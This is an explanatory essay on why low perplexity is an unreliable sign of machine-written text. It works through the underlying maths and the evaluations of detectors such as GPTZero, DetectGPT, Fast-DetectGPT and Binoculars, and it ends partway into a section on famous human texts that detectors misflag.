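# Why low perplexity is a poor signature of machine-written text, and what replaces it

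## What perplexity measures and why low values suggested a machine

Detecting machine-written text means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given passage. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text will continue; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Teachers, publishers and conference organisers want detectors, as do the AI companies themselves, which try to limit the amount of machine-written text in the data for their next models. Detectors usually have only the text itself to work from.

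The first widely used detection tools relied on perplexity, a number that is low when a language model could have predicted the text easily and high when it could not. A model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so its text should have low perplexity, whereas people choose words for other reasons. This reasoning holds often enough that an industry grew out of it, but it also fails in ways that a few lines of algebra predict.

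### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*).

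A language model writes by drawing one token from a probability distribution, adding it to the text and computing a new distribution for the next token, so each draw affects what follows. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a sentence that begins "The sun". The token "also" is unlikely to come next, but a random draw will sometimes produce it. "Rises" then becomes more probable, because the training data contain Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises*.

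Most systems adjust the model's distribution before sampling from it. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) describe the usual adjustments in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, making likely tokens likelier, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. A low temperature, a small k or a small p shifts the output towards tokens to which the model gave high probability, and early detectors relied on this shift.

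Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities gives a number too small to manage, so practitioners work with logarithms. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero for a token that was certain and more negative for less likely tokens. The average loss per token is the average of these log-probabilities over the text, with the sign flipped. Perplexity is the exponential of that average loss.

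Take the five-token sentence "The soup was too hot", and suppose a model gives its tokens the following (invented) probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| soup | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| too | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| hot | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to about 11.5, the average is 2.30, and the exponential of 2.30 is 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens at every step. If the sentence ended in "purple" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would rise to about 48. Scores for short texts vary so much because a single odd word, here one in five, can nearly quintuple the perplexity.

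Perplexity is closely related to entropy and easily confused with it. Perplexity is calculated for a particular text under a particular model, whereas entropy is a property of a source of text. It is the average unpredictability of the source's next token, given the text before it, to someone who knows the source's true probabilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two tokens each time, the source has an entropy of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A source that always continues in the same way has an entropy of zero.

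Researchers adopted perplexity to grade models and still use it that way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for comparing different developers' models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's figures, and noted that the measure describes the raw model before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In this use the text stays the same and the models vary, so a lower number means a better predictor. A detector instead uses a single model, the scoring model, to compare different texts. Its users hope that differences in perplexity come from who wrote the texts, but they may just as well come from the subject, the genre, or how often the scoring model met the text in training.

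A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a verdict, such as flagging every text with a perplexity below 20. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Raising the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human-written one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

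The AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no school or court would accept. For example, if the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.77 catches only about 10% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

### GLTR and GPTZero

The idea reached the public in 2019 with GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), a free tool that Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush built at Harvard and an IBM laboratory. They assumed that text generators sample mostly from the few most probable tokens in order to sound natural. Their tool ran a text through a scoring model, either GPT-2 (OpenAI's model of that year) or Google's BERT, and coloured each word by its rank among the model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple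 for anything lower. Machine text came out almost entirely green and yellow, while newspaper articles and scientific abstracts showed a good deal of red and purple.

The tool was meant to help human readers, and in a trial with 35 students, accuracy at telling real text from fake rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. Gehrmann and his co-authors also tested the statistics without human readers, using 50 articles from each of six sources. The human texts were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. The machine texts came from GPT-2 at two sampling settings and from the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporter of sports and election results. Counting how many words fell into each colour gave an AUROC of 0.87. The average probability of the words, the statistic closest to perplexity, gave only 0.71, and that figure varied by 0.25 depending on which sources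 they left out of training.

The same paper mentions that researchers in 2008 had found the opposite pattern, with machine text less predictable than human text. Gehrmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to better language models, which seems right. The reversal should have worried people more than it did, because if the direction of the signal depends on the current state of the generators, low perplexity is not an inherent property of machine writing.

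ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, and on 2 January 2023 Edward Tian put a detector called GPTZero online. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week, enough to crash it. One of its two indicators was perplexity, which Tian illustrated in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* with a sentence beginning "Hi there, I am an AI". Continuing with "assistant" gives low perplexity, while "potato" gives high perplexity and makes a human author more likely.

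Burstiness, the second indicator, is how much perplexity varies over a document. GPTZero's public explanations give no formula, but a natural reading is the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. On that reading, three sentences with perplexities of 10, 12 and 11 have a burstiness of about 0.8, and three with 5, 60 and 14 have one of about 24. Tian argued that people vary their phrasing while a model applies the same rule to every word. *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews coloured by their perplexity under GPT-2. The machine's reviews had evenly low perplexity, while the human ones were mostly low with sudden spikes. Emi, whose company Pangram sells a competing detector, grants that the method works some of the time.

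Tian also offered a rule of thumb that a perplexity above 85 more likely than not means a human author, though he added that no absolute scale exists. Dubois and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 14 for 2,000 human-written English texts. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average loss of 2.99, or a perplexity of about 20, for essays by American schoolchildren scored with a small Llama model from Meta. A threshold of 85 would label nearly all of those essays machine-written. Newer scoring models predict all text better, including human text, and different models split text into different tokens, so a threshold tuned on one model is useless on another.

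GPTZero replaced both indicators with a neural network in autumn 2023, less than a year after its launch (GPTZero, *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*). Raw perplexity is now used mainly as a baseline in research. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on text that five recent open models had written to instructions, without telling the detector which model wrote each text. Plain likelihood, which ranks texts as perplexity does, averaged an AUROC of 0.772. It scored 0.902 on answers to general questions from an internet forum but only 0.600 on answers to biomedical research questions, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

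Wang and colleagues' main finding also seems to conflict with burstiness. At each position, they measured how widely the scoring model's prediction was spread across possible next words, regardless of which word actually followed. They then measured how sharply the peaks in that spread stood out against its average. Machine text had sharper peaks. They connect this with a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that people distribute information evenly so that listeners can keep up. GPTZero's measure was based on the words actually chosen, sentence by sentence, so the two observations can both be correct. But the popular account, that people write unevenly and machines evenly, is at best true of one way of measuring.

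### What the loss consists of

The conditions under which the score works are quite exact. Let human text come from a distribution p, let machine text come from q, and let r be the scoring model. Average the loss over everything a human might write next, weighting each possible token x by its true probability p(x):

average loss on human text = −Σ p(x) log r(x)

Subtracting and adding log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

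−Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / r(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖r)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of human writing. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from scoring with r instead of p. It is zero when r matches p exactly and positive otherwise. The same steps for machine text give H(q) + KL(q‖r). Each average therefore adds how unpredictable the author is to how badly the scoring model fits that author, and a single perplexity value cannot separate the two.

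For example, in a toy language with three tokens, the scoring model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The human author uses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, machine A with 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and machine B with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Author | Entropy | Extra loss from the wrong scorer | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.03 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
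| Machine A | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Machine B | 0.64 | 1.40 | 2.04 | 7.7 |

Early detectors were designed to catch text like Machine A's. Machine B's text is nearly as predictable as A's to anyone who knows its patterns, but it scores as far more "human" than the human's text because those patterns differ from the scoring model's.

Real models behave much like this. Radvand and colleagues prove that as a text gets longer, its average loss converges to the sum in the identity, and the chance of a large deviation shrinks exponentially with length, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones. When the scoring model wrote the text, the extra loss vanishes and only the model's own entropy remains. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows this experimentally. The losses of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on their own output stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy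 throughout. But when the Llama model scored a long text by a different model, ChatGPT o1 Pro, the loss was several standard deviations above the entropy.

A detector therefore works only if H(p) + KL(p‖r) exceeds H(q) + KL(q‖r) by more than the spread between documents. Longer texts average out chance variation in word choice, but they don't remove the differences between genres, such as legal contracts and diaries, or among the millions of human authors, each with their own p.

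Al Ali and colleagues found a wide gap in average loss between human and machine text in a general Czech corpus, mostly newspapers and magazines. Human text averaged 3.30 and matching text from OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.14, with standard deviations just under 0.3, so the gap is about four times the spread. If the losses follow bell curves, as they roughly do, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 98% of the machine texts and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the human ones. But the same threshold would wrongly flag roughly 85% of abstracts from Czech university theses written in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Thesis abstracts are a predictable genre, and the loss on these averaged 2.34, close to GPT-4o's average, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

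The method can fail through any term in the inequality. On the machine's side, H(q) can rise because a user has increased the sampling temperature, which makes the same model's text less predictable. In Dubois and colleagues' data, the average perplexity of one small Llama model's output went from 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5 to 38 at 1.0, with human text in between. KL(q‖r) can also rise, either because a paraphrasing tool has moved the wording away from what the scoring model predicts or because a different model wrote the text.

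A prompt can raise the perplexity a detector measures, even when nobody intends it to. A model answering a request draws its words from a distribution that depends on the request, but the detector has only the answer. Wang and colleagues trace part of the failure of some newer detectors to this gap, and Gehrmann and colleagues had already named a hidden opening text as a possible weakness of GLTR in 2019.

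A human writer's H(p) may be low because they have a small vocabulary or their genre prescribes the phrasing, and detectors then wrongly flag their text. Memorised text is a different case, because the identity concerns averages over everything an author might write, and a single famous document can fall far below its author's average. If the document appeared thousands of times in the scoring model's training data, the model gives almost all its probability to the exact next word, and the loss drops towards zero.

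Low loss can therefore mean either that a model wrote the text or that the model has seen it before. A membership inference attack tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an idealised model that fits its training data perfectly, the same statistic is optimal for this test and for detecting machine text. The paper also evaluates seven such attacks and five detectors on both tasks. Methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

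### The missing half of the comparison

The best statistic for detecting machine-written text is the text's probability under the machine divided by its probability under a human author. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test detects more machine-written text at the same false positive rate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the simplest form of this test, which calls a text machine-written if the machine was at least as likely as a human to produce it.

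Perplexity is a proxy for the top of that fraction, the probability that a machine would write the text, but it leaves out the bottom, the probability that a human would. Better scoring models do not fix this central fault. Suppose a ten-token sentence is the stock opening of a business letter, which a machine and a human would each produce with a probability of one in a million. The ratio is 1, so the sentence is not evidence either way. A machine would produce a second, more unusual ten-token sentence with a probability of 10⁻¹², and a human would produce it with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The ratio is 1,000, which is strong evidence for the machine. But the first sentence has a perplexity of about 4 and the second about 16, so a detector that looks for low perplexity would wrongly rank the first as more likely to be machine-written.

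The average logarithm of the ratio is KL(q‖p) for machine text and −KL(p‖q) for human text. If the two distributions differ, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the sign of the average correctly identifies the source for any pair of authors. The gap in average loss, however, can shrink to zero or change sign, as it did with machine B.

Even the stand-in for the top half is often poor. Ideally the detector would score the text with the model that wrote it, but that model is rarely known, and some providers do not reveal token probabilities. Radvand and colleagues report that these probabilities are available from OpenAI, Cohere and some of Google's Gemini models, but not from Anthropic's Claude. The detector also lacks the prompt.

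Even a perfect ratio would miss some machine texts. Varshney and colleagues show that, if tokens were independent, the share missed by the best test at a fixed false positive rate would fall roughly as e to the power −n·KL(p‖q), where n is the number of tokens. At 250 tokens, that factor is below 1% if the divergence is 0.02 per token, but about 60% if it is 0.002. A model that imitates human writing more closely has a smaller divergence, so detecting its output requires a longer text.

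The denominator can't be computed directly because nobody has the distribution of human writing. Detectors can only approximate it, as Koike and colleagues point out. Binoculars uses a second language model as a reference. DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT compare the text with slightly altered versions of itself, on the assumption that a machine's own wording is unusually probable relative to those versions.

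## DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: attempts to correct the raw score

A likelihood-based detector computes its score from a scoring model's token probabilities. It usually needs no training on labelled examples, so nobody has to collect new human and machine texts whenever a chatbot changes. Anyone with an open model can run such a detector, and a user who doubts a verdict can check how much each token contributed to it. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, three detectors from 2023 and early 2024, kept these advantages and replaced raw perplexity with a relative measure. They compare a text's probability with the probability expected for its subject and context, and they differ in how they estimate the expected value.

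### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, based their detector on small rewrites. If a model wrote a passage, replacing a few words should usually lower the passage's probability under that model. If a person wrote it, the same change may raise or lower the probability. The procedure has three steps:

1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the words are missing, and let a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Do this 100 times to get 100 slightly different versions.
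2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of each version under the scoring model.
3. Subtract the versions' average from the original's value. A large positive difference suggests that the scoring model wrote the text.

With x for the original, x̃ for a rewritten version and p for the scoring model, the formula is:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A text with a large d is near a local peak of probability, since most small changes make it less probable. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text. They also divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities, which adds about 0.02 to the AUROC. The rewrites have to be sensible language. Filling the gaps with random words worked badly because nonsense lowers the probability of any text.

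Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's passage on an odd subject has a log-probability of −310, and its rewrites average −322 with a standard deviation of 6, for a DetectGPT score of 2. A person's stock business letter of the same length has a log-probability of −250, and its rewrites average −251 with the same standard deviation, for a score of about 0.2. Raw perplexity would rank the letter as more likely to be machine-written. DetectGPT ranks the two correctly because it compares each text with its own rewrites, and the rewrites of a passage on an odd subject also have low probability.

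DetectGPT works because each language model arbitrarily gives some phrasings higher probability than others. T5 has different patterns, so when it replaces parts of a passage the scoring model generated, the new wording is less probable under the scoring model. Human writing doesn't follow the scoring model's patterns in the first place, so the replacements lower its probability only slightly. Mitchell and colleagues compare these patterns to an implicit watermark.

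The DetectGPT paper tested the method on five open models. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of human-written news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, then scored its own output. On news, the average AUROC rose from 0.83 with raw log-probability to 0.97 with DetectGPT. It rose from 0.82 to 0.92 on Wikipedia text and from 0.95 to 0.97 on stories. For news by the largest model, GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier statistic. A single DetectGPT threshold also separated human and machine text fairly well across four kinds of writing, which raw perplexity cannot do.

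These results depend on access to the model that generated the text. Detection got worse when Mitchell and colleagues scored one model's text with another, and later tests on ChatGPT showed that the drop could be large.

### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT is slow because changing an early word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process all 100 versions from the beginning. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by considering alternative tokens one position at a time instead of rewriting whole texts.

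At each position the detector keeps the original text up to that point and considers which tokens could have come next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model that has just read "President" gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. Fast-DetectGPT draws 10,000 alternatives from such a distribution at every position and compares the actual tokens with them. The alternatives never become part of the context, so one pass through the text supplies all the probabilities. The score is:

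d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of the sampled alternatives, and σ is their standard deviation. Both can also be calculated exactly, without sampling. If the same model proposes and scores the alternatives, −μ is the entropy of its predictions, summed over the text, and the numerator is the log-likelihood plus that entropy. A predictable word therefore doesn't raise the score where every alternative was equally predictable, and an unlikely word lowers it only a little where no word was much more likely than the others.

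On the same news data, five runs took DetectGPT about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes. Fast-DetectGPT was 340 times faster and also more accurate. The table gives Bao and colleagues' AUROCs, averaged over three kinds of text. The five open models scored their own output, but GPT-Neo, a small open model, had to score the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in their place.

| Detector | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
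|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

DetectGPT outperformed raw likelihood when the model that generated the text also scored it, but did much worse than raw likelihood when a different model scored it. Fast-DetectGPT performed best in both cases. It detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%.

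If a model draws its tokens straight from the distribution that supplies the alternatives, its average log-probability equals μ, so its texts score zero on average. Bao and colleagues found that human passages also clustered near zero, so plain draws would score no higher than those passages did. The machine passages scored around 3, which means they were more predictable than ordinary draws from that distribution. Sampling at a low temperature or with top-k has this effect.

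### Binoculars and the capybara problem

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) use the term "capybara problem" for the trouble that an unseen prompt causes. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer describes a large rodent making discoveries about black holes, so it has a high perplexity for a detector that doesn't see the prompt. DetectGPT labelled the passage human, and GPTZero put the chance of machine authorship at 49.71%.

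Their detector, Binoculars, divides the loss that a text has by the loss one would expect a machine's text to have in the same contexts. It uses two closely related models with the same vocabulary. One is Falcon-7B, a base model, which means that its only training was to continue text. The other is Falcon-7B-Instruct, the version with further training to answer as an assistant. The score is:

B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

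Binoculars divides the text's average loss under the assistant version of a model by the average loss that the base model's predictions at each position would have under the same assistant version. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Suppose a text has reached "The capybara peered through its", and only three tokens can follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Base model | Assistant version | Loss under assistant version |
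|---|---|---|---|
| telescope | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| glasses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| whiskers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The expected loss is the average of the last column, weighted by the base model's probabilities: 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 1.08. If the text continues with "telescope", the ratio at this position is 0.51 / 1.08, or 0.47. With "whiskers" it is 2.1. For a whole text, the detector divides the average actual loss by the average expected loss.

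GPT-4's capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 (a perplexity of 9) and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies an expected loss of about 3.0. The score was below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled the passage as machine-written. A human-written recipe with a log-perplexity of 1.80 (a perplexity of 6) and an expected loss of 1.85 would score 0.97 and be labelled human, although its perplexity is lower than the capybara passage's.

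The correction is only partial because the expected loss does not account for the first appearance of "capybara", which nothing earlier in the text made likely. The correction helps only with later words, whose context already contains a capybara.

In the best-known result in favour of likelihood-based detection, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%, with no training on ChatGPT's output. But the news set had only 2,500 human texts, and 0.01% of 2,500 is a quarter of a text, so the figure means that the detector flagged none of them. Zero out of 2,500 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%. The texts were also easy to classify, since raw perplexity under Falcon already had an AUROC of 0.99 or more on all three sets. The Binoculars ratio did better only at very low false positive rates,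 where it raised detection of news articles from 65% to 95%.

Binoculars did worse on newer GPT-4 output. It caught about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in a public collection from 2023. In March 2024, Hans and colleagues sent prompts from the same collection to the then-current GPT-4, and Binoculars missed 75 of the 129 answers. It missed only 4 of 129 from Google's Gemini.

### Shuffled sentences

A more recent detector, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), compares a text's perplexity under GPT-Neo before and after shuffling. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the whole text is a single sentence. La Cava and Tagarelli reasoned that a model's sentences depend closely on what comes just before them, so shuffling should raise perplexity more for machine text than for human text. They found that it usually did.

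The detector turns the two perplexities into five numbers, including their difference and their ratio. For each number, it has one fitted curve for the distribution among human texts and another for machine texts. It checks which curve makes each number more probable, then classifies the text by majority. La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, meaning it needs no training examples. But fitting the curves requires labelled human and machine texts from the same genre, so the method loses some of the independence that made the older detectors attractive.

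La Cava and Tagarelli tested a new method, Luminol-AIDetect, on RAID, a large benchmark with text from 11 models in eight genres. Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, compared with 0.5% for Binoculars and 1.7% for Fast-DetectGPT. It missed 3.1% of machine texts, more than Binoculars (1.7%) but fewer than Fast-DetectGPT (4.4%). Its miss rate was highest for scientific abstracts, at 15%.

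Luminol-AIDetect had its clearest advantage in languages other than English. On news articles in 18 languages, it missed 8.7% of machine-written texts on average, compared with 58% for Fast-DetectGPT and 82% for Binoculars. Binoculars caught nearly all the machine-written texts in English but none in Arabic or Russian. Luminol-AIDetect still missed half of those in Slovenian. It also depends on its scoring model, though it seems to do so less than the other detectors. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised its false positive rate by about six percentage points.

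### An AUROC of 0.217

Another measurement seems to show Binoculars failing completely. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) uses 200 samples from M4, a public collection of human and machine texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts. Under GPT-2, the machine texts had an average perplexity of 30.2 (spread 12.2) and the human texts 40.0 (spread 19.3).

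The averages differ in the expected direction, but the groups overlap heavily. If the spreads are standard deviations and the values roughly follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.67. A threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 66% of the machine texts and wrongly flag 40% of the human ones. Creanga and Dinu's AUROCs for a perplexity-based detector on the wider collection are consistent with this estimate, ranging from 0.50 on Wikipedia to 0.76 on scientific abstracts.

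Creanga and Dinu also compressed the texts with Gzip, which shortens repetitive text the most. The machine texts compressed less, to 59% of their original size, compared with 54% for the human texts. They suggest that models generate safe continuations but use a wider vocabulary. Length may explain part of the difference, since short texts compress poorly and the machine texts averaged 50 verbs against 62 for the human texts, which suggests they were shorter.

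Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.217 and an accuracy of 50.3% in their test. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. Here, the machine text received the higher "machine" score in only 21.7% of pairs of one machine text and one human text. Reversing every comparison would give an AUROC of 0.783, so the score did contain information about authorship.

The most likely cause is a sign error. Low Binoculars scores indicate machine text, whereas the usual AUROC calculation assumes that high scores do. *DACTYL* (2025) includes an instruction to multiply Binoculars scores by −1 for this reason. Creanga and Dinu don't say which way they read the score or which two models they used. Their perplexity results do run in the expected direction, which makes a real inversion less likely. A test by Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) also makes it less likely, because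 Binoculars did well on English texts from M4, with an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) On some other collections in the same test, its F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.50.

A real inversion is still possible. Dubois and colleagues found AUROCs close to 0 for Binoculars on text sampled at temperatures above 1, even with the score's sign correct. Most of Creanga and Dinu's machine texts came from Bloomz, an older open model whose writing is unusual. In *M4* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, several detectors trained on Bloomz text identified only about a tenth of the text from a Cohere model. Even a corrected AUROC of 0.783 would therefore be weak evidence about how Binoculars handles current chatbots.

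### What the corrections leave in place

The relative scores remove much of the difference between easy and hard topics and much of the effect of an unseen prompt. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), raw log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.871 on unaltered text and Binoculars had 0.976, averaged over nine combinations of text collection and generating model. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) found that several later detectors that need no training did substantially better than the classical likelihood scores at low false positive rates, on text that included output from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

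But the expected value in each of these scores also comes from a language model, so it changes with the model used. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) ran the same detectors with three scoring models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two benchmarks, including RAID.

| Detector | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Falcon-7B (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
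| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With Qwen, the newest scoring model, both corrected scores ranked texts less accurately than raw likelihood did. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 64% of machine texts with Llama and 35% with Qwen. Jiang and colleagues call the result very surprising and suspect the cause is Qwen's training as an assistant that reasons before it answers, which may have changed the probabilities these methods rely on. If so, switching to a better scoring model can make a detector worse in ways nobody can predict.

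Even the order of the two models affects how well Binoculars works. In *MOSAIC* (2024), its average AUROC on RAID fell from 0.95 to 0.74 when two Llama models swapped roles. Adapting the scoring model to the suspected generating model doesn't reliably help. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports that one adaptation method raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.974 to 0.990, while another lowered it to 0.866.

This sensitivity makes published figures hard to compare. La Cava and Tagarelli report that Binoculars missed under 2% of RAID's machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Jiang and colleagues, using Falcon and a selection of RAID texts by chatbots, report that it missed about a third at a false positive rate of 5%. The selections differ, but the gap is so large that only comparisons within one paper are worth much.

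Scores for human and machine text also still overlap because these methods, like raw perplexity, don't measure how likely a human would be to write the text. The expected loss describes what a model would do, so it cannot distinguish a human from a machine that writes like one. Memorised documents can still look machine-written for the same reason. Some generators also produce text whose perplexity is already close to that of human writing. One example is LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in words across the whole text instead of writing from left to right. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that LLaDA's paraphrases had an average perplexity of 44.6, against 43.0 for the human originals and 18.4 for paraphrases by an ordinary Llama model.

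Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars do worst on scientific writing, where accusations are most serious. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) covers 23 versions of language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the median detection rate was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. Their median AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.67, respectively. The highest detection rate for any version was 30.3%, by Binoculars on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A journal that screened submissions with either detector at a 1% false positive rate would miss at least 95% of the machine text from a typical model and would still flag one honest author in a hundred.

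## The Declaration of Independence and other predictable human texts

In October 2024 the detector ZeroGPT rated the US Declaration of Independence as 97.93% AI-generated, according to the Dallas Express, citing the news site Decrypt. The best-known explanation is that the Declaration has very low perplexity because language models have nearly memorised it. Nobody outside ZeroGPT can confirm that low perplexity caused the rating, since most commercial detectors keep their methods secret, but anyone can check whether the text is predictable.

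In a March 2025 post on the blog of his company, Pangram, a competitor of ZeroGPT, Emi ran the Declaration through GPT-2 and coloured low-perplexity words blue and high-perplexity words red. The text came out a deep, even blue, like the machine-written restaurant reviews in the same post, and the famous first sentence was a deeper blue than the rest. The post does not include the perplexity values.

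Training lowers a model's average loss over a huge collection of text, and a document that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times in that average. Suppose the words "When in the Course of human" appear 1,000 times in the training data and "events" follows 990 times. The loss over those 1,000 positions is lowest when the model gives "events" a probability of 0.99, its observed share, and the loss on that word is then only 0.01. A real model doesn't quite reach this minimum, because its parameters must also fit the rest of the training data, but repetition brings it close. Emi explains the low perplexity of the Declaration's first sentence this way, since other texts reproduce that part most often. Tian gave the same explanation for the US Constitution in a 2023 Ars Technica article, which the AI Incident Database reprints.

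Penn (2024) notes in *Mind Readings* that the Declaration's long list of complaints against the king repeats "He has" at the start of one sentence after another, with similar words and line lengths. After a few such sentences, a model can predict the next opening even if it has never seen the document before. This repetition probably lowers the perplexity of the list, but it can't explain why the first sentence, which comes before the list, has the lowest perplexity of all.

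### Memorised and templated text

Memorised text is predictable because it was in the scoring model's training data, usually many times. Templated text, such as a contract, lab report or form letter, is predictable because convention leaves the writer few choices, so it stays predictable even if no model has been trained on that particular document.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction among passages that Pythia, a family of open models, can complete word for word, producing the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. Most of these passages had at least six copies in the training data, and the natural-language ones were largely web boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legal text. Others followed a pattern with only one logical continuation, such as a rising series of numbers, which a model can complete perfectly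 even if it never saw them in training. Contracts leave more choice than a number series, but the same principle applies to their fixed wording.

The two kinds of text have low-loss tokens in different places. The table compares a sentence from the Declaration with one from an imaginary lease. The losses are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Passage | Part | Words | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
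| Memorised | We hold | 2 | 6.50 |
| | these truths | 2 | 0.75 |
| | to be self-evident, that all men are created equal | 9 | 0.09 |
| Templated | The Tenant | 2 | 3.10 |
| | shall pay rent of | 4 | 2.50 |
| | £840 | 1 | 6.00 |
| | on the first day of each month | 7 | 1.55 |

The memorised sentence has a perplexity of about 1.8 and the lease about 2.6, so a detector based on perplexity would flag both. In the memorised sentence, the loss is close to zero once there are enough words to identify the source, even on an unusual word like "self-evident". The lease's conventional wording also has low loss, but the rent, which the model can't predict, accounts for nearly half of the total. Changing the rent from "£840" to "£910" would barely affect the lease's perplexity, whereas the memorised sentence's loss would rise sharply if "truths" became "facts".

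### Famous texts under Binoculars

Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars on 11 well-known texts that models had probably memorised. Three scored below the threshold of 0.901, so the detector labelled them machine-written. The table shows six of the 11, with log-perplexities converted to perplexities.

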